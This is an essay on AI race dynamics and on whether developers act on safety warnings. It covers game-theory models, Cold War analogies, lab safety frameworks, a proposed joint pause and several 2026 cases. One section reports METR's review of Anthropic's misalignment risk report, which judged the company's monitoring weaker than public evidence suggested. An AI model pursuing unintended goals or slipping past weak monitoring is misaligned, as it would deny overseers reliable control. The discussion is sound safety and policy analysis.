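Suppose a warning shows that even careful systems fail half the time, so that the chance of success falls from s to s/2. When nobody knows anyone's ability, this halves the benefit of winning. It also halves what a team loses by skimping on safety, because there is less success to lose. The two still balance at the same s, so both teams take the same precautions as before, and the risk in the example rises from 50% to 75%.

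If the warning instead convinces teams that a disaster would be far worse than they had thought, it can make them more careful. If they come to see the gap between success and disaster as twice as large, a rival's success looks half as bad by comparison, which has the same effect as halving the enmity. The risks then fall to those in the right-hand column of the table.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe is. The simplest case is a player that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway. If the catastrophe would do the player the same harm whoever caused it, the player faces that harm whether or not it deploys. Only the prize then affects its decision, even if it learns that the harm would be enormous.

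Whether developers act on warnings depends a good deal on whether they think their own caution reduces the danger. A company with nine reckless competitors may reasonably think it doesn't, but a government that can restrain several of the leading companies at once has less excuse for failing to act.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hope to gain, but a company that develops more capable AI sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three would lengthen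 this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

The companies in this model already know how dangerous AI is, so they would learn nothing from a warning. They race because they would lose out by delaying. A company moving at racing speed will accept one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by at least 0.083. Without commercial competition, a reduction of 0.0075, about one-eleventh as much, would be enough.

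Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The model helps explain such a race, but it is not evidence that real companies race this hard. Competition also matters less if the danger is smaller. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, competition accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the main case.

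If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit disappears. In the model, AI takes 15 of the 18 months to get halfway between the two milestones, so a warning at that point would leave three months to act on it.

Racing can also shorten the lead time after a warning. If developers treat a warning as a reason to hurry, and the lead time falls from 24 months to 12, an 18-month response comes six months late even in calm conditions. Upheaval would have to cut the response time by a third for the response to arrive on time.

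Gan also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms keep adjusting their speed as they approach a safety threshold. When the risk is high, the firms do not race forever, which is a more hopeful result than the one for players who ignore the size of a catastrophe. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, because each needs to know whether the other is also slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer, but the teams in their model choose only once and have no agreement to keep.

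### Sputnik, the bomb and Cuba

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city. Within a year the Pentagon had set up the research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had created NASA and approved about a billion dollars for education, much of it for science and languages. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was also ahead in missiles, and the United States built more of its own. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

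The United States government responded very quickly to a launch it had not expected. Its response was to accelerate, which it could begin doing without asking anyone else.

It is hard to imagine governments getting a more vivid warning of a shared danger than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the dangerous parts of nuclear work, inspect every country, and see that violators were punished, with no government able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it would not give up its veto.

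A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both the American and Soviet governments saw the danger, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs.

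The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a better result. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Both agreements came within ten months of the crisis, well under the 18 months used for a calm response in the earlier examples.

Unlike in 1946, both sides had nuclear weapons by then, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The hotline cost almost nothing and fixed a problem from the crisis, when one of Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to receive and decode. Each country could detect tests in the atmosphere with its own instruments, and the treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Diplomats had also been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so they had proposals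 ready.

The agreements also did little to change who was ahead. Both countries went on testing underground and building warheads. For AI, a direct line for reporting accidents would be comparable in scale to the hotline, while a halt to training would be closer to the Baruch Plan. Three famous cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to expect that, long before rivals agree to stop, they will agree on measures that demand little of them and can be checked.

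### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Some have provisions for cases where a competitor goes ahead without safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

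In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its protections partly as recommendations for the whole industry, which would work only if the other relevant developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic had once promised not to train models beyond certain levels of danger without adequate safeguards, but it allowed for an exception if rivals were reckless. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought everyone should do. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

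Such exceptions can make sense, because if a dangerous model is already on sale, a second company may protect nobody by withholding a similar one. But they also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose one developer blocks 40% of attempts at misuse and two others block 90%. A rule requiring those two only to remain more protective than the first would let them drop to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team reduces its precautions in response to the others.

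OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is useful because the announcement would be a warning to governments. A company that weakens its promises can still act cautiously. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model nine months after it rewrote its policy.

### A pause that others can check

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a solution to this problem in *When AI builds itself*. Most of the essay describes how much of the company's research AI already does. By May, for example, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its systems. The essay then argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were reliable ways to verify it.

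A joint pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheats could take the lead. Anthropic pointed out that arms-control treaties had solved comparable problems, but only after decades of building trust and developing inspection methods, and it didn't think there was that much time.

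A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argued that this would achieve much less because it would change who was in front without creating the wider discussion that is missing. Gan's model supports the claim that a lone pause would change who was in front. Anthropic's argument is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to stop, although its later delay is some evidence that the argument was not only an excuse.

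Others doubted that a joint pause could happen at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before Anthropic's essay appeared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and explains why the race can't slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that American antitrust rules might prevent even companies that want to cooperate from doing so, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks much like a cartel.

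Interest in the idea continued into July, when a letter asked for tools to verify a slowdown and for every company to be held to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a milder White House accord, making voluntary commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Stan (2026) reported that they had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards.

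The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Better safety work can lower the risk at a given speed, but not by enough in the model. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the starting share, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Still, auditors who learn to inspect these companies in 2027 might later be able to verify a pause.

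### Three warnings in 2026

Three cases from 2026 give some idea of who acts on a warning when competitors are close behind.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Weaknesses in cryptography | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google | Highway patrol officers, among others |
| Who had authority | Anthropic, over its own model | The companies, over their research; the US government made a request | California |
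| How long action took | Anthropic restricted the model from its launch in April | Private talks from the summer, pauses from October, a public warning on 2 December | California issued its order on 11 November, and Waymo went further within about a week |
| What changed | Selected organisations got the model first, and a model of the same class went on general release on 9 June | Companies paused some research and hurried to replace their encryption | Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide |

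Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Within weeks they had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and fixing them had become harder than finding them. Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

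Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On that estimate, a competitor on the trend would have matched Mythos in about November, and Anthropic released it generally before a third of that lead had passed. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised similar concerns about hacking. Competition probably best explains why the restriction was so short, but the new safeguards may also have made a longer one unnecessary. Competition didn't prevent Anthropic from imposing the restriction, when it was ahead and had time to wait.

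The US government was less satisfied, or at least had other concerns. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. In August the White House and the companies settled on a voluntary framework for government review of new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the rules private, which made it hard for smaller companies to know what to expect.

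**Cryptography.** In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

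The announcement followed months of secret talks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and that the government asked them to pause. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, feared among other things that China might steal the work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. A day later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all complied. One of the sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October.

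This is the best recent example of competitors pausing together. The group was small, one trusted agency could speak to all of them, and the pause covered only a narrow kind of research. Companies also had a selfish reason to adopt the remedy, because a company that replaces its own encryption is safer whether or not its rivals do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

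The pause itself was harder to sustain. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause used up almost two thirds of that lead in this one field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the research instead. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless thought the government was right to decide how such work should happen.

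Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA had enough influence to get a quick pause, but it may not have the authority to keep one going. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public, so the government may act on more warnings than outsiders know about.

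California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported in November that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

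The evidence that Waymo's cars were dangerous overall was weak. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California acted anyway, in response to a specific, visible failure. Its regulators already had the power to give the order, could limit it to freeways, and could reverse it. Waymo might lose customers to competitors, but California did not need those competitors to agree or have to worry about losing ground to China. The regulators' existing authority explains the order much better than competition does.

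### A warning without a regulator

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report examined the company's claim that misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

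METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that an AI is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as those abilities grow. If the limits would have kept the risk low for another 12 months at the old pace of progress, they would do so for only a little over six months at the 1.9-fold pace that METR reported in November. Competition therefore shortens the time anyone has to act on the review.

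METR could publish its doubts but could not give Anthropic orders. By the MIRI team's criteria, the review was also unlikely to rouse the public, because it was neither visceral nor sudden. Anthropic announced its delay 41 days later, but METR's assessment of Anthropic's accelerating research had also come out by then, so it is impossible to isolate the review's effect. METR's lack of authority seems to best explain why nobody outside the company had to respond.

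### Rivalry between states

No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese companies. On 19 November the US began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a client note from Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies had been using chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips abroad.

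Chip controls could make the race safer or more dangerous. In the 2013 model, when both sides know how far ahead the leader is, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6. If controls widen the lead to 0.5 and leave the enmity unchanged, safety rises to 1, the maximum. But if they also double the enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.5, below the original 0.6. For the race to become safer, the leader would also have to use its larger lead to take precautions rather than to get further ahead.

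Congress was considering even stricter controls in early December, which suggests that American politicians mostly want a longer lead. A longer lead might allow American companies to pause for a few months after a serious warning. But it would also give the Chinese government less reason to believe that an American proposal for a joint pause was sincere, much as Soviet leaders distrusted a plan that left the Americans with the only bombs.

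### How much upheaval had to do with it

Upheaval explains little about any of these outcomes. Anthropic restricted Mythos before the summer's hacks and outages, and California could deal with Waymo regardless of what was happening in Washington. The companies paused their cryptography research around the midterms, when Congress was least likely to pass anything, but they didn't need a law to do so. Alarm even seems to have hurried the defensive work. After the NSA's public warning, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption.

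These cases probably make the people involved look more responsive to warnings than they are, because a warning that everyone ignored would be less likely to make the news. The upheaval of 2026 was also mild compared with what a slow takeoff might bring. Mass layoffs could make a government less willing to restrain companies that were still growing and paying taxes, and a war scare could make a joint pause with China unthinkable. Competition and upheaval would then be hard to tell apart, because fear of falling behind would be one of the main causes of the political upheaval.
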